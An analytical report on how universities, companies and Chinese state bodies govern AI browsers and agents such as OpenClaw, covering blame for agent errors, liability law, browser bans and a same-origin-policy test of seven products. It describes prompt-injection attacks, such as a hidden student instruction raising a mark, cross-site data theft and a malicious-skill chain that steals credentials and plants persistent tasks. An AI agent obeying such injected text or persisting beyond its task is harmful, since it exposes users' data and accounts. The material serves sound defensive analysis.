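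### Blame without control

At either university, the lecturer would have to answer for the mark of 85 that a student obtained with a hidden instruction. This looks unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this kind of unfairness after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system and the people who designed and ran it.

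One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed, then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems and called for better control-room design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe that helped trigger the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

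The lecturer's position resembles the operators' in some ways. The student's instruction was invisible, a vendor built the agent that followed it, and the university's marks system could not detect who was typing. But the operators were doing their assigned jobs with equipment they had not chosen, while the lecturer chose to use the agent. That difference would shrink if the department cut the time it allowed for marking because it assumed everyone now used one.

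*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) turns Elish's idea into a test. People who answer for an organisation's results need both discretion and a reason to fear punishment, but those in a moral crumple zone have reason to fear punishment without the discretion. The lecturer could decide whether to start the agent and what to tell it, but had almost no discretion once it was running unattended.

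Refusing to hold the lecturer responsible creates the opposite problem, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains how an agent that commits a crime could leave no one to answer for the harm. The agent has no legal personhood, and the developer could not predict what it would do. The user prompted the agent but could not predict its actions either, because a hallucination or someone else's injected text may have diverted it. Holding the user responsible closes the gap but risks turning the user into a crumple zone.

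The user's excuse is weaker than it sounds, because someone who cannot predict a particular act may still know that acts of that kind happen. A lecturer who has read Missouri S&T's guidance knows that an agent may do things the user did not intend, and Vermont warns specifically about hidden instructions. The lecturer could have foreseen that something in a file of student comments might misdirect the agent, even though they could not have foreseen the 85.

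People who are told they are responsible may not feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible responses. Participants whom the support system restricted to a single response felt less morally responsible if the drone crashed, but they did not assign more responsibility to the AI or its developer. The experiment measured feelings in a simulation, and unlike the restricted participants, the lecturer could always refuse a proposed action and type the mark by hand. Still, it suggests that a person given an approval button may be formally in charge without feeling very responsible.

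### Delegating as something one answers for

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a reply to the charge of unfairness. They argue that people who delegate to an agent are answerable for what it does, even when they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. They controlled whether to delegate and on what terms.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a research group head who has an agent handle her correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining requests. Approving each action would take up the time she hoped to save. But if she looked only at overall patterns, she might notice too late that the agent had been putting off her students for a week or forwarding unpublished manuscripts. Baum and colleagues therefore want her to do much of the oversight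 before the agent starts, by setting out its purposes, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must consult her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions.

The lecturer's responsibility is then narrower than blame. Baum and colleagues call it strict moral answerability, which involves giving reasons to the people who have a claim to them. In the case of the marks, the lecturer would have to explain to the other students how a classmate got an 85, whether or not a more careful lecturer would have prevented it.

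Luck remains a problem for Baum and colleagues' view, and they discuss it among the objections. Two lecturers could give identical agents the same instructions, and only the one with a dishonest student would have anything to explain. This difference is easier to accept when answering for an agent means giving an explanation than when it means losing a job.

The reply also depends on users having real precautions to take. For Baum and colleagues, a person must be able to express what matters in a form the agent can follow, check what it did against those instructions, and change them in time to affect the next round. They would postpone using high-risk agents that cannot meet these conditions. An agent on a borrowed login meets them poorly, because the marks server neither confines it to one course nor logs its entries separately. The only fully reliable precaution is not to use the agent.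 The argument for holding users answerable therefore also gives Missouri S&T a reason to make them wait.

The university is responsible for some of the precautions anyway. Jisc's *Agentic AI roundtable* (2026) records the view that "Delegation cannot mean abdication", and that institutions must define where human oversight is mandatory and tell staff and students clearly what they remain responsible for. Missouri S&T's guidance does not yet do this well, because it gives four different signals.

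### What German law leaves open

Universities can decide whom they hold responsible under their own rules, but the law determines who pays for damage and who is bound by an agent's promises. The August 2026 issue of the German research network DFN's legal newsletter for universities covers both questions. *KI-Agenten im Recht* (Friedl, 2026) begins with AJ Stuyvenberg, an American software engineer who used OpenClaw to help buy a car. The agent emailed dealers to ask for offers and forwarded each offer to their competitors. Stuyvenberg paid less than the target price, but Friedl points out that such an agent could also buy the wrong car, or several cars.

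An injured person might first turn to the manufacturer. A new EU directive on product liability, which Germany must put into national law by December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products and lets people harmed by defective ones claim compensation. Friedl finds several limits. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, including the destruction or corruption of data but not mere data loss. It excludes property and data used solely for professional purposes. A claim also requires proof that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people may expect or the law requires. It is unclear how a court would apply that test to an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction, since no vendor knows how to prevent this completely.

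The directive would give the university almost no help with the eighty marks. Only natural persons can claim under it, which excludes a university, and it doesn't cover a marks database because the data serves only professional purposes. Claims in contract or tort remain possible under German law, but Friedl expects difficult arguments over how much care a user owes and which losses count. Friedl thinks that asking permission before irreversible actions would reduce the risk but not remove it.

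Friedl is more cautious about contracts than Wharton, which assumes that a user is responsible for any action an agent takes. Nobody disputes that an agent can conclude a contract for its user by transmitting a binding declaration. But German courts have not decided whether this holds in every case, or whether an agent can behave so unpredictably that its declaration no longer counts as the user's. The user might also be able to rescind the contract or have its terms adjusted. If a German university adopted Vermont's rule and treated everything an agent orders as the lecturer's own doing, a court might still find that the lecturer never agreed to buy it.

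## Mid Sweden University, Gartner and the blocking of AI browsers

Mid Sweden University banned particular programs, whereas Wharton and Missouri S&T wrote rules about who or what may use an account. The university's decision, MIUN 2026/461, announced on 17 February 2026, lists three AI browsers: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and The Browser Company's Dia. Two months earlier Gartner, a technology advisory firm, had told companies to block all AI browsers.

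An IT department can enforce a ban on specific AI browsers more easily than a ban on agents acting under a user's login, because it can check which browsers are installed, while an agent's clicks look like the user's. But the list of banned browsers goes out of date as soon as a vendor adds an agent to a browser that isn't on it.

### What Mid Sweden prohibited

Mid Sweden University bans anyone from installing or using the three browsers on its computers, tablets and phones. Its announcement is inconsistent about private devices. The opening bans the browsers on any private device connected to the university network, which would include a student's laptop on the campus Wi-Fi. The detailed instructions ban them only on private devices used for work, including work done through university cloud services, a VPN (an encrypted connection into the university's network) or other remote connections.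 Under those instructions, a lecturer at home could not read university email in Comet, but a student on campus could shop with it. The university probably meant the detailed version.

If Mid Sweden University finds someone using an AI browser in its operations, it contacts that person, who must uninstall the browser immediately and may not use it again without explicit approval. The university mentions no other penalty and doesn't explain how it would find these browsers on devices it doesn't manage.

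The university gives five risks:

- people may gain access to personal data, research data or other sensitive information without permission;
- malicious or compromised websites may manipulate the browser;
- phishing and similar deception may lead the AI to reveal information or bypass safeguards;
- data may go to cloud services, some of them outside Europe, without sufficient control;
- the university may not know how, where and when somebody processes, stores or passes on the data.

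Mid Sweden attributes the danger to the browser having the same access as its user, so one person's mistake can harm the whole university. Wharton also starts from this shared access but is more concerned with accountability. Mid Sweden doesn't discuss who would be responsible for eighty wrong marks, or how anyone could tell the agent's entries from the lecturer's.

The ban exempts standalone AI services that have no direct access to the browser, files or internal systems, as long as the user chooses what to enter. A lecturer could paste an essay question into a chatbot if the university had approved it for work. The exemption doesn't prevent leaks, because the lecturer could also paste in the class list. But the lecturer would have to do that deliberately, and the chatbot could not change a student's mark.

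Some products are neither banned browsers nor exempt chatbots. An assistant built into a word processor, for example, can read files. Chrome is not on the banned list, but in late January 2026 Google added a mode that lets its Gemini assistant type into web pages. Mid Sweden's requirement that staff use only approved AI tools probably covers both, but staff who remember only the three banned browsers could easily miss that.

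### How data protection law enters the reasoning

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes an organisation responsible for the personal data it handles and requires it to show that it handles the data lawfully. Mid Sweden concludes that the five risks together are incompatible with the requirements of the GDPR, information security and responsible information management. It cites no particular GDPR article and does not claim that every use of an AI browser breaks the law.

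Suppose the lecturer opens the course page in an AI browser and asks which students have not handed in an essay. The browser may send the page, including names and marks, to its maker's servers. The GDPR requires the university to have a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf. It also sets conditions for sending the data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A lecturer who installs the browser privately accepts the maker's terms as an individual, so the university still has no contract with the maker. The university might also be unable to tell a student where their marks had been sent.

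The maker of an AI browser could remove some of these problems by signing a contract with the university, keeping the data in Europe and documenting what it stores. Wharton already restricts agents under a Penn contract less than commercial ones. But a contract would do little about malicious websites and phishing, which are a problem wherever the servers are.

A university can also restrict the data people use with AI browsers instead of blocking the browsers. The University of Toronto's *AI on autopilot* (2025) advises people to avoid agentic browsers for now when handling confidential information, such as student records or unpublished research. A lecturer there could have an agent search for recent studies but should not have it enter marks. This approach preserves more of the benefit of AI browsers than Mid Sweden's ban, but it relies more on the lecturer, who has to remember that the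 browser running the literature search may still be signed in to the marks system.

### Gartner's advice to companies

In Gartner's report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. They defined an AI browser as one with a sidebar that sends page content to an AI service and the ability to carry out tasks on websites, according to Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban*. This definition would include Chrome with its new Gemini mode, so it covers more than the three browsers Mid Sweden named.

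Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the firm's reasons, two of which involve an attacker. Prompt injection could make the agent act against its user's interests, or a phishing site could trick the browser into giving up the user's credentials. Toronto gives a university example of the phishing risk, in which a faculty member asks an agent to fill in a grant application and the agent enters their details into a convincing fake portal.

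An agent could also do damage without an attacker. Gartner expects agents to make mistakes because of faulty reasoning, including expensive ones such as booking the wrong flights. It also warns that the browser's sidebar could send confidential material to the cloud, a loss it calls "irreversible and untraceable".

Gartner also worries that staff will tell the browser to complete their compulsory security training. The agent would be doing what its user wanted, and no data need leak. But the training system would record that the employee had finished a course they never read, and the employer would rely on that record. This is a small example of the accountability problem, because the log shows the employee's account but not that an agent was using it.

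Gartner partly blames default settings that put user experience ahead of security. A company could change those settings, but Gartner doubts that would be enough. It expects agents' mistakes to remain a concern and says organisations with a low tolerance for risk may need to block AI browsers "for the longer term". A university could reasonably apply that view to its payroll system but not to library searches.

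As an alternative to blocking, Gartner says a company can assess whether the AI service behind a browser is secure enough and teach staff that anything they view could go to that service. Two executives who spoke to TechNewsWorld thought the assessment impractical. Will Tran of Spin.AI, a security company, said vendors would not let customers audit how their models work. Akhil Verghese of Krazimo, an AI consultancy, pointed out that the terms of service may change after a customer has checked them. If they are right, a contract would only partly address Mid Sweden's concern about transparency.

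Gartner does not appear to have revised its advice to block AI browsers in 2026. Mirolyubov and Watts helped write a February guide to secure enterprise browsers, which give a company more control over what staff do on the web. Palo Alto Networks (2026), which sells such a browser, reproduces their forecast that 30% of enterprises will use the technology by 2029 to audit and control browser extensions. At its security summit in June, Gartner (2026) presented advice on securing AI agents. A company could follow all of this advice and still block AI browsers.

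### A test of seven browsers

The best evidence on the security risk comes from *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, by Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington. They examined how AI browsers treat the same-origin policy, a rule dating from 1995 that stops a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another. For example, it prevents a malicious page in one tab from reading the email open in the next.

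An AI agent can undermine this rule because it may need to see both pages to do its job. If the agent follows instructions on the malicious page, it can pass that page information from the other one, even though the browser still keeps the sites' own code apart.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests in late January and early February 2026, on the latest stable version of each product. They built test websites on separate domains and manually gave each agent the same kinds of requests. Some tests checked what the agent could see, including content from one site embedded in another site's page, as advertisements often are. Others checked whether the agent could read what the user had typed, act on the page, or use information from earlier chats. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages by itself.

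| Browser or assistant | Reads embedded content from another site | Reads a password shown as dots | Types into a page when the user asks | Follows instructions on the test page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, in its new mode | No |
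| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Four of the seven products could read across sites within a page. All seven could access pages as they appeared to the signed-in user, which confirms that these products normally work under the user's own login. In Atlas's Agent Mode, the user first had to turn on a logged-in setting, which then stayed on.

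Roesner and Kohlbrenner used Atlas's Agent Mode to steal data in both directions between a web page and another site embedded in it. They considered theft by the embedded site more worrying, because a malicious advertisement could take information from whatever page displayed it. A teaching platform that shows outside material beside student records could have the same weakness.

The other three products that read across sites met the conditions for the same theft, but the researchers did not find an instruction that worked on them. OpenAI declined their report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack. This objection has some force, since the basic test asked the agent to do what the page instructed, and a real victim would be unlikely to ask for that. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner had assumed that injection was possible, because other researchers had shown it repeatedly,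 and set out to learn how much damage would follow. They did not measure how often attacks succeed or how many people have suffered one.

Other risks would matter to the lecturer even if no data left the university. A hostile page could make an agent submit a form on another site, which in the lecturer's case might change a student's mark. Claude for Chrome could also run code inside any page. An agent might store a false statement from one website in its memory and later repeat it as fact, so a user who asked for their bank's phone number could get a fraudster's. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) explains that AI browsers keep a running history of the user's instructions, what the agent has seen and how it responded. Text from one site may therefore influence what the agent does on the next.

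The results only partly support Mid Sweden's list. Two of the browsers on the list, Atlas and Comet, were among the four riskier products, but so were Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini, which the list does not name. The researchers did not test Dia. The products with the weakest agents had the strongest protection, which suggests that a ban should be based on what an agent can do. Even such a ban would need care, because Edge's Copilot could not type into a page but was the only assistant that freely read several tabs from different sites. Microsoft, which makes Edge, supported the research with gifts.

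The tests are now ten months old, and the makers have had time to change their products. But the security firm Trail of Bits reached a conclusion similar to Roesner and Kohlbrenner's in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), which demonstrated working attacks that took users' data. The firm did not name the products because the vendors had declined to coordinate disclosure.

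### What the makers accept about prompt injection

Browser makers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that OpenAI has acknowledged that no model can be perfectly protected against it. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks, and warns users who loosen its limits that "Claude can take most actions on the internet now". Google tries to restrict Gemini to sites related to the task, but the researchers could not tell how it chooses those sites or whether a hostile page could influence the choice.

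Like OpenAI, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects some prompt injections to succeed and says developers should limit what a successful one can reach. David C was writing about language models in general and did not recommend banning AI browsers, but the advice counts against using one in a login session with access to a whole university's systems.

An attacker needs only one success, so the risk grows with the number of agents, even if each one rarely fails. Suppose each agent resists 99 of every 100 hidden instructions, and an attacker gets one instruction to the agents of eighty staff. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%.

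Asking the user to confirm each action would stop some of these attacks. In the Washington tests, confirmation requests often blocked the researchers' simple attempts. But the researchers cite earlier work showing that people do not reliably notice warnings and grow tired of frequent prompts, so they want protection built into the browser. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". In their paper, the researchers recommend that users avoid the agents for now, but on their website, updated in April, they advise only caution.

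### Whether people will use them anyway

Gartner's critics mostly accept that the risks are real but doubt that blocking will reduce them. Security Boulevard makes the case at greatest length:

1. The danger comes from AI agents and cloud services, and the browser is only one place where people meet them. An employee who pastes a confidential document into a chatbot leaks it just as surely as a sidebar does.
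2. People under pressure to be productive will find ways round a block.
3. Agents are also appearing inside software that companies cannot do without, such as Microsoft 365 and Slack.

It concludes that companies should buy tools that monitor and protect agents, and it names several products. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, made a milder version of the argument to Infosecurity Magazine. He called blanket bans "rarely sustainable long-term strategies" and recommended assessing each AI service.

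The comparison with pasting is the weakest part. Somebody who pastes a document has chosen it, whereas a sidebar may send whatever is open. A chatbot with no access to the browser also can't book a flight or submit a form. Mid Sweden's exemption follows this distinction closely. The point about built-in agents is better, since a university that bans Comet still has to decide what the assistant in its email program may do. But that is a reason to extend the rules to those assistants, and the university at least has a contract with its email supplier.

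Workarounds are a serious problem, especially on private devices. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security told TechNewsWorld that people try new tools at home and then carry the habit into work through personal devices and synchronised browser settings. Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. In Stacker's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), 91% of executives said their organisations had such policies. These figures cover AI tools in general, so they don't show how many people would defy a ban on AI browsers. People who secretly use a chatbot may be more careful with a program that can spend money or send messages in their name.

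A block is still useful even if some people evade it, because it stops those who would have installed the browser without thinking about it, and on a managed laptop it stops most of the others. Barr also believes websites can easily recognise AI browsers by their distinctive behaviour. Barr meant this as a warning about attackers, but a university could use the same behaviour to identify the browsers and block them from its marks system, even on a lecturer's own laptop. This would work better against Comet than against an agent that operates the lecturer's ordinary browser, the kind Wharton expects not to detect. If Comet were blocked, the lecturer might switch to a program the university knows even less about.

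Some defenders of blocking see it as temporary. reddogsecurity, in *Why CISOs Should Block AI Browsers Now (And What That Actually Means)*, proposes blocking by default until vendors provide:

- defences against prompt injection that customers can verify;
- AI processing on the user's device or in strict isolation;
- records of the agent's actions that nobody can alter unnoticed;
- a default setting that stops data leaving the company.

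Companies that make exceptions would require a fresh sign-in for sensitive applications and monitor what the browser does. In Alger (2025), Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser protection, suggests also restricting the sites an AI browser can reach, even when the company trusts the browser's maker. Publishing conditions like these would give makers something to work towards and let staff see why they are waiting. Mid Sweden allows for approval but has not announced what a browser must do to get it.

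### Policies that exist but are not checked

A ban may fail because people evade it or because nobody enforces it. Delinea (2026), a company that sells access-control software, released a survey on this in late September. *Survey Identifies Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (Parker, 2026) reports that it covered 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees that were using or testing AI.

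Almost all the IT and security leaders (99.7%) said their organisation had a formal policy on which data AI tools and agents may access. Only about 51% said it checked access against the policy in real time, and 19% said it could detect in real time when an agent had gone outside its intended scope. Delinea calls the difference an enforcement gap. The company has an interest in finding such a gap because it sells products to close it, but the answers are plausible. Writing a policy takes little effort, while checking an agent's requests as they arrive requires systems that can recognise the agent.

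In the survey, 87% of the leaders reported a known or suspected incident in the past year in which an AI tool or agent had accessed more sensitive information than its task required. This is the survey's most alarming figure, but it should be read with more caution. Few of the organisations could detect such access as it happened, so many of the reports may rest on later investigation or guesswork. Organisations without these controls could also have missed incidents, so the true figure might be higher or lower.

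Half of the IT leaders said their organisations limit an agent to the employee's existing permissions. Parker points out that this can give the agent access that the employee has built up over years. If a lecturer once sat on an admissions committee and never lost the access, the agent might be able to read applicants' files that have nothing to do with this term's marks. Checking every request against the lecturer's permissions in real time would not prevent this. Blocking AI browsers would not prevent it either, because any other agent working for the lecturer would have the same access.

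## OpenClaw bans at universities, companies and Chinese state bodies

Blocking AI browsers at a university doesn't address agents that work without a browser, the best known of which is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, uploaded it in November 2025, and OpenAI hired him the following February, according to Reuters. By May 2026, universities, technology companies and Chinese state bodies had restricted it.

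### How OpenClaw differs from an AI browser

Users install OpenClaw on a computer, connect it to a separate language model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and send it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack. It can then read and change files, run commands, send email and operate other programs. Users can add abilities by installing "skills", which are packages that other people publish on the public site ClawHub.

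An AI browser mostly works on web pages, usually with its user at the screen. OpenClaw runs in the background and has access to the whole computer. A lecturer on a train could text it to enter the eighty marks, and the agent on the office computer would find the spreadsheet, open the marks system and start typing. If the system required a second factor, the lecturer could approve the prompt on the same phone.

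OpenClaw also keeps credentials, scheduled tasks and saved instructions from one job to the next, which gives an attacker more to work with. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes how an attack could unfold:

1. An attacker publishes a harmful skill on ClawHub, perhaps disguised as a useful tool.
2. A user installs it, or the agent does so without asking.
3. The skill collects the tokens and saved credentials that the agent uses.
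4. The attacker uses them to enter the user's accounts through the ordinary interfaces, where the activity resembles legitimate automation.
5. The attacker adds a scheduled task or a standing instruction, so that control continues after the original job has finished.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) said that numerous OpenClaw skills clearly contained malware, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*. heise online's *Over 60 security vulnerabilities in AI assistant OpenClaw resolved* reports that the BSI's emergency response team also listed 67 security issues in OpenClaw's own code, most with a threat level of "high". Users had to install an update to fix them.

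OpenClaw still spread quickly. Steinberger said it drew 2 million visitors within a week of its release, Bizhankook reported. *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?* (Cowell, 2026) reports that more than 250,000 users starred the project within four months on GitHub, where developers share code. A star is closer to a bookmark than an installation, so that figure measures interest better than use. People also bought computers to run it. In February, Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* reported that large Korean online shops had sold out of the Mac mini, a small Apple desktop that suits the program.

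### The University of Helsinki's ban

The University of Helsinki bans OpenClaw from its centrally managed devices, citing ethics, information security, data protection and risk management. It does not explain the ethical reasons, but it says the program's "architecture and operating logic" and extensive access rights put research, teaching, personal data and the university's whole IT infrastructure at risk.

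The university banned OpenClaw as a precaution. It had already found the agent on some of its devices, but nobody had reported any damage. It acted because interest in OpenClaw was growing and the risk was higher than it would accept. The lack of reported damage is only mildly reassuring, because an email that OpenClaw sent from a lecturer's account would look like one the lecturer had written.

The university could find those installations because it manages the devices. Its announcement does not cover a lecturer's own laptop, even if OpenClaw reads university email there.

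Helsinki also banned "similar personal agent platforms", and named IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot as examples. It explained that an open-source project can change its name and reappear in new versions. OpenClaw was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it got its current name in late January, and the first change followed a trademark complaint from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anyone may also copy the code, alter it and release the result under another name.

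Microsoft's advice to security teams includes a search of a company's computers for programs called "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot". The search covers all three of the project's names but would miss ZeroClaw. A rule that named only OpenClaw wouldn't cover ZeroClaw either.

A rule about similar tools is harder to interpret than a ban on OpenClaw itself. A coding agent from a large vendor can also read files and run commands, and Helsinki's three examples don't make clear whether a programmer may use one. Staff can check a laptop for OpenClaw themselves, but they may have to ask the IT department which other tools count as similar.

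### What the research exemption reveals

Helsinki may allow OpenClaw for AI research. Researchers must apply to Sasu Tarkoma, the dean of the Faculty of Science, and any project that gets permission must meet three conditions:

- the agent runs in an isolated environment;
- its accounts exist only for this purpose and have limited rights;
- all the information it processes is open or synthetic.

A researcher could test how often OpenClaw obeys instructions hidden in students' notes by setting up a separate machine with a copy of a marks system, inventing eighty students, and giving the agent an account that opens nothing else. If the agent followed a hidden instruction to record an 85, it would raise only a fictional student's mark.

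Helsinki's three conditions limit what the agent in this experiment can reach: the machine holds none of the researcher's files, the accounts are not the researcher's, and the data would do no harm if it leaked. The agent would still be as unpredictable as one on a lecturer's laptop, because Helsinki doesn't require the researcher to approve its actions, check its skills or choose a model that resists prompt injection. The ban is therefore mainly about an autonomous program's access to real people's accounts and data, and much less about autonomy itself.

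The Star reported that one security researcher used the term "lethal trifecta" for OpenClaw's combination of access to private data, communication with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content. Helsinki's exemption removes the private data but can leave the other two. The agent may still read a hostile web page and send its author a message, but it has nothing confidential to send.

Separate accounts also keep the agent's entries in the audit log apart from the researcher's. Helsinki doesn't mention this benefit, but it would be the main one under Wharton's argument about oversight.

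Microsoft recommended nearly the same conditions in February. It advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer, and tells organisations that want to evaluate it to use a dedicated machine, dedicated credentials with few rights, and data that isn't sensitive. Unlike Helsinki's notice, it also recommends regularly checking the agent's saved instructions for rules nobody intended and often reinstalling the whole system, because an instruction planted during one experiment could otherwise affect the next.

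These conditions also rule out most of what people want OpenClaw to do, because they keep it from seeing the user's inbox or calendar. The lecturer could not use the exemption to enter real marks, which are neither open nor synthetic data, and an administrator who wanted help with email would not qualify as an AI researcher.

### Four other universities

Other universities restricted OpenClaw for similar reasons but set different limits. UCLA Health, which runs the hospitals and clinics of the University of California, Los Angeles, published a *Note on Agentic AI Tools*. The University of Central Florida (UCF) included its rule in a list of tools, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools*. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026) published its notice on 27 March. Colorado State University issued an advisory that the news site Claw Times quotes at some length.

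| University | Tools | Where the restriction applies | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | OpenClaw and similar personal agents | Centrally managed devices | AI research, on three conditions |
| Colorado State | OpenClaw | University-owned and managed devices, and any university-related information | Research, by application |
| UCLA Health | OpenClaw and other agents with high-level access to a user's computer | UCLA Health's networks and devices | None mentioned |
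| Central Florida | OpenClaw | All university systems | None mentioned |
| CUHK | OpenClaw and its variants | Machines connected to the campus network | None mentioned |

UCLA Health bans the widest range of tools, including the versions that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are releasing. It calls the level of access these tools need "inherently dangerous". Although Helsinki's exemption suggests that "inherently" is too strong, because OpenClaw can run without access to anything valuable, the description fits how UCLA Health's staff are likely to use an agent, since hospital work usually involves patients.

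Central Florida says only that OpenClaw is an "insecure platform", but its wider policy suggests that the lack of a vendor contract is another obstacle. The university relies on contracts with AI vendors to protect its data, and with the right contract it may approve a tool even for highly restricted information. Someone who downloads OpenClaw for free gets no such contract. The university is also expanding its own cloud environments for tools without an agreement, so it could in principle host a personal agent there one day.

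Colorado State's ban covers information as well as devices. It tells students and staff not to use OpenClaw to "access, process, or store university-related information", which would bar a lecturer from using it to enter marks at home. Researchers who apply for an exception must describe their purpose, how sensitive the data is, what safeguards they propose and how long they need the tool. Unlike Helsinki, Colorado State does not appear to rule out real data in advance.

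Colorado State also requires people who have already installed OpenClaw to revoke its permissions to services such as Microsoft 365, Canvas and OneDrive, because deleting the program from a laptop would not necessarily cancel that access. The university recommends that they check sent email, cloud storage and calendars for anything unexpected, but they have to rely on memory to recognize what they didn't do themselves. If the services recorded the agent's actions separately from the user's, the IT department could list them.

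CUHK tells people not to process personal data with any agentic AI tool. This matters more for the lecturer than the ban on OpenClaw, because students' marks are personal data and switching to another agent would not help.

AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent* counts more than a dozen university notices about OpenClaw in mainland China between 9 and 12 March, though a jobs website is not an ideal source. Zhuhai College of Science and Technology reportedly banned OpenClaw from the whole campus and scanned for violations. Jiangsu Normal University instead told users to run it on isolated virtual machines or in the cloud, and to keep it off the public internet.

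### Companies that restricted it

Meta's threat to dismiss people who installed OpenClaw on ordinary work laptops was unusually severe, but other technology companies shared its concern. In early February, Naver and Kakao, South Korea's largest internet companies, and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun restricted the tool internally. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that Kakao restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices, saying it wanted to protect the company's "information assets". Korean companies had not openly banned a particular AI tool since early 2025, when many restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek.

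In May, Kakao connected OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its platform for letting outside agents use services. Claw Times reports that the platform offers about 200 sets of tools through the Model Context Protocol and already worked with ChatGPT and Claude. This is compatible with Kakao's earlier decision to restrict OpenClaw, because PlayMCP limits an agent to the actions that Kakao and its partners have chosen to offer, while an agent on an employee's laptop could have all of the employee's access.

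The company CloudOne Digital came closest to banning agents from using an employee's login. Its *Company-Wide Security Alert* forbids staff to link OpenClaw to "browser sessions where you are signed into company services", or to use a personal device running OpenClaw to reach the company's VPN, its Wi-Fi or any application behind single sign-on. Anyone who has tried the tool, "even briefly", must tell the security team, which can then replace tokens and keys the agent may have accessed. Helsinki's rule, by contrast, would allow a lecturer to run OpenClaw on a home computer and leave it signed in to work email.

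### Chinese agencies, state enterprises and banks

The Chinese restrictions reached far more people, but their extent is less certain because both main reports relied on unnamed sources describing unpublished notices. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by The Star, some notices banned certain employees of state banks and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office computers, and on personal phones that used the company's network. Others required only prior approval. Several organisations also told staff to report existing installations so they could be checked and possibly removed. One source said that a ban extended to the families of military personnel.

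Reuters also found that restrictions varied. One source said that regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on their own devices. Another, at a government agency, had been warned about it and advised not to install it, but not banned outright from doing so. Reuters could not establish how widely the ban applied. Private companies and ordinary users could still run OpenClaw, so it is an exaggeration to say that China banned it.

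The Chinese authorities shared some of Helsinki's worries, including leaks, deleted data and outside attacks, but they also had political ones. Bloomberg linked the notices to President Xi Jinping's treatment of data as a matter of national security and to the Communist Party's fear of losing control over a powerful technology. A university ban protects students whose records a lecturer might expose through OpenClaw, but a state that bans it for officials may also be protecting its own secrets and power.

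Local governments were meanwhile promoting OpenClaw. The Tom's Hardware article *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications. A research centre under Shenzhen's health commission held a training session that thousands attended. Local officials presented these efforts as part of "AI plus", Beijing's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

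A government can consistently subsidise private OpenClaw developers and ban the software from a state bank's office computers. A project in Futian, another Shenzhen district, is harder to reconcile with the restrictions because the district had used OpenClaw to create an agent for civil servants' work. Reuters could not tell whether the new restrictions would end such projects. Futian might have isolated its agent and limited its accounts, which would fit Helsinki's reasoning, but Reuters doesn't describe the setup.

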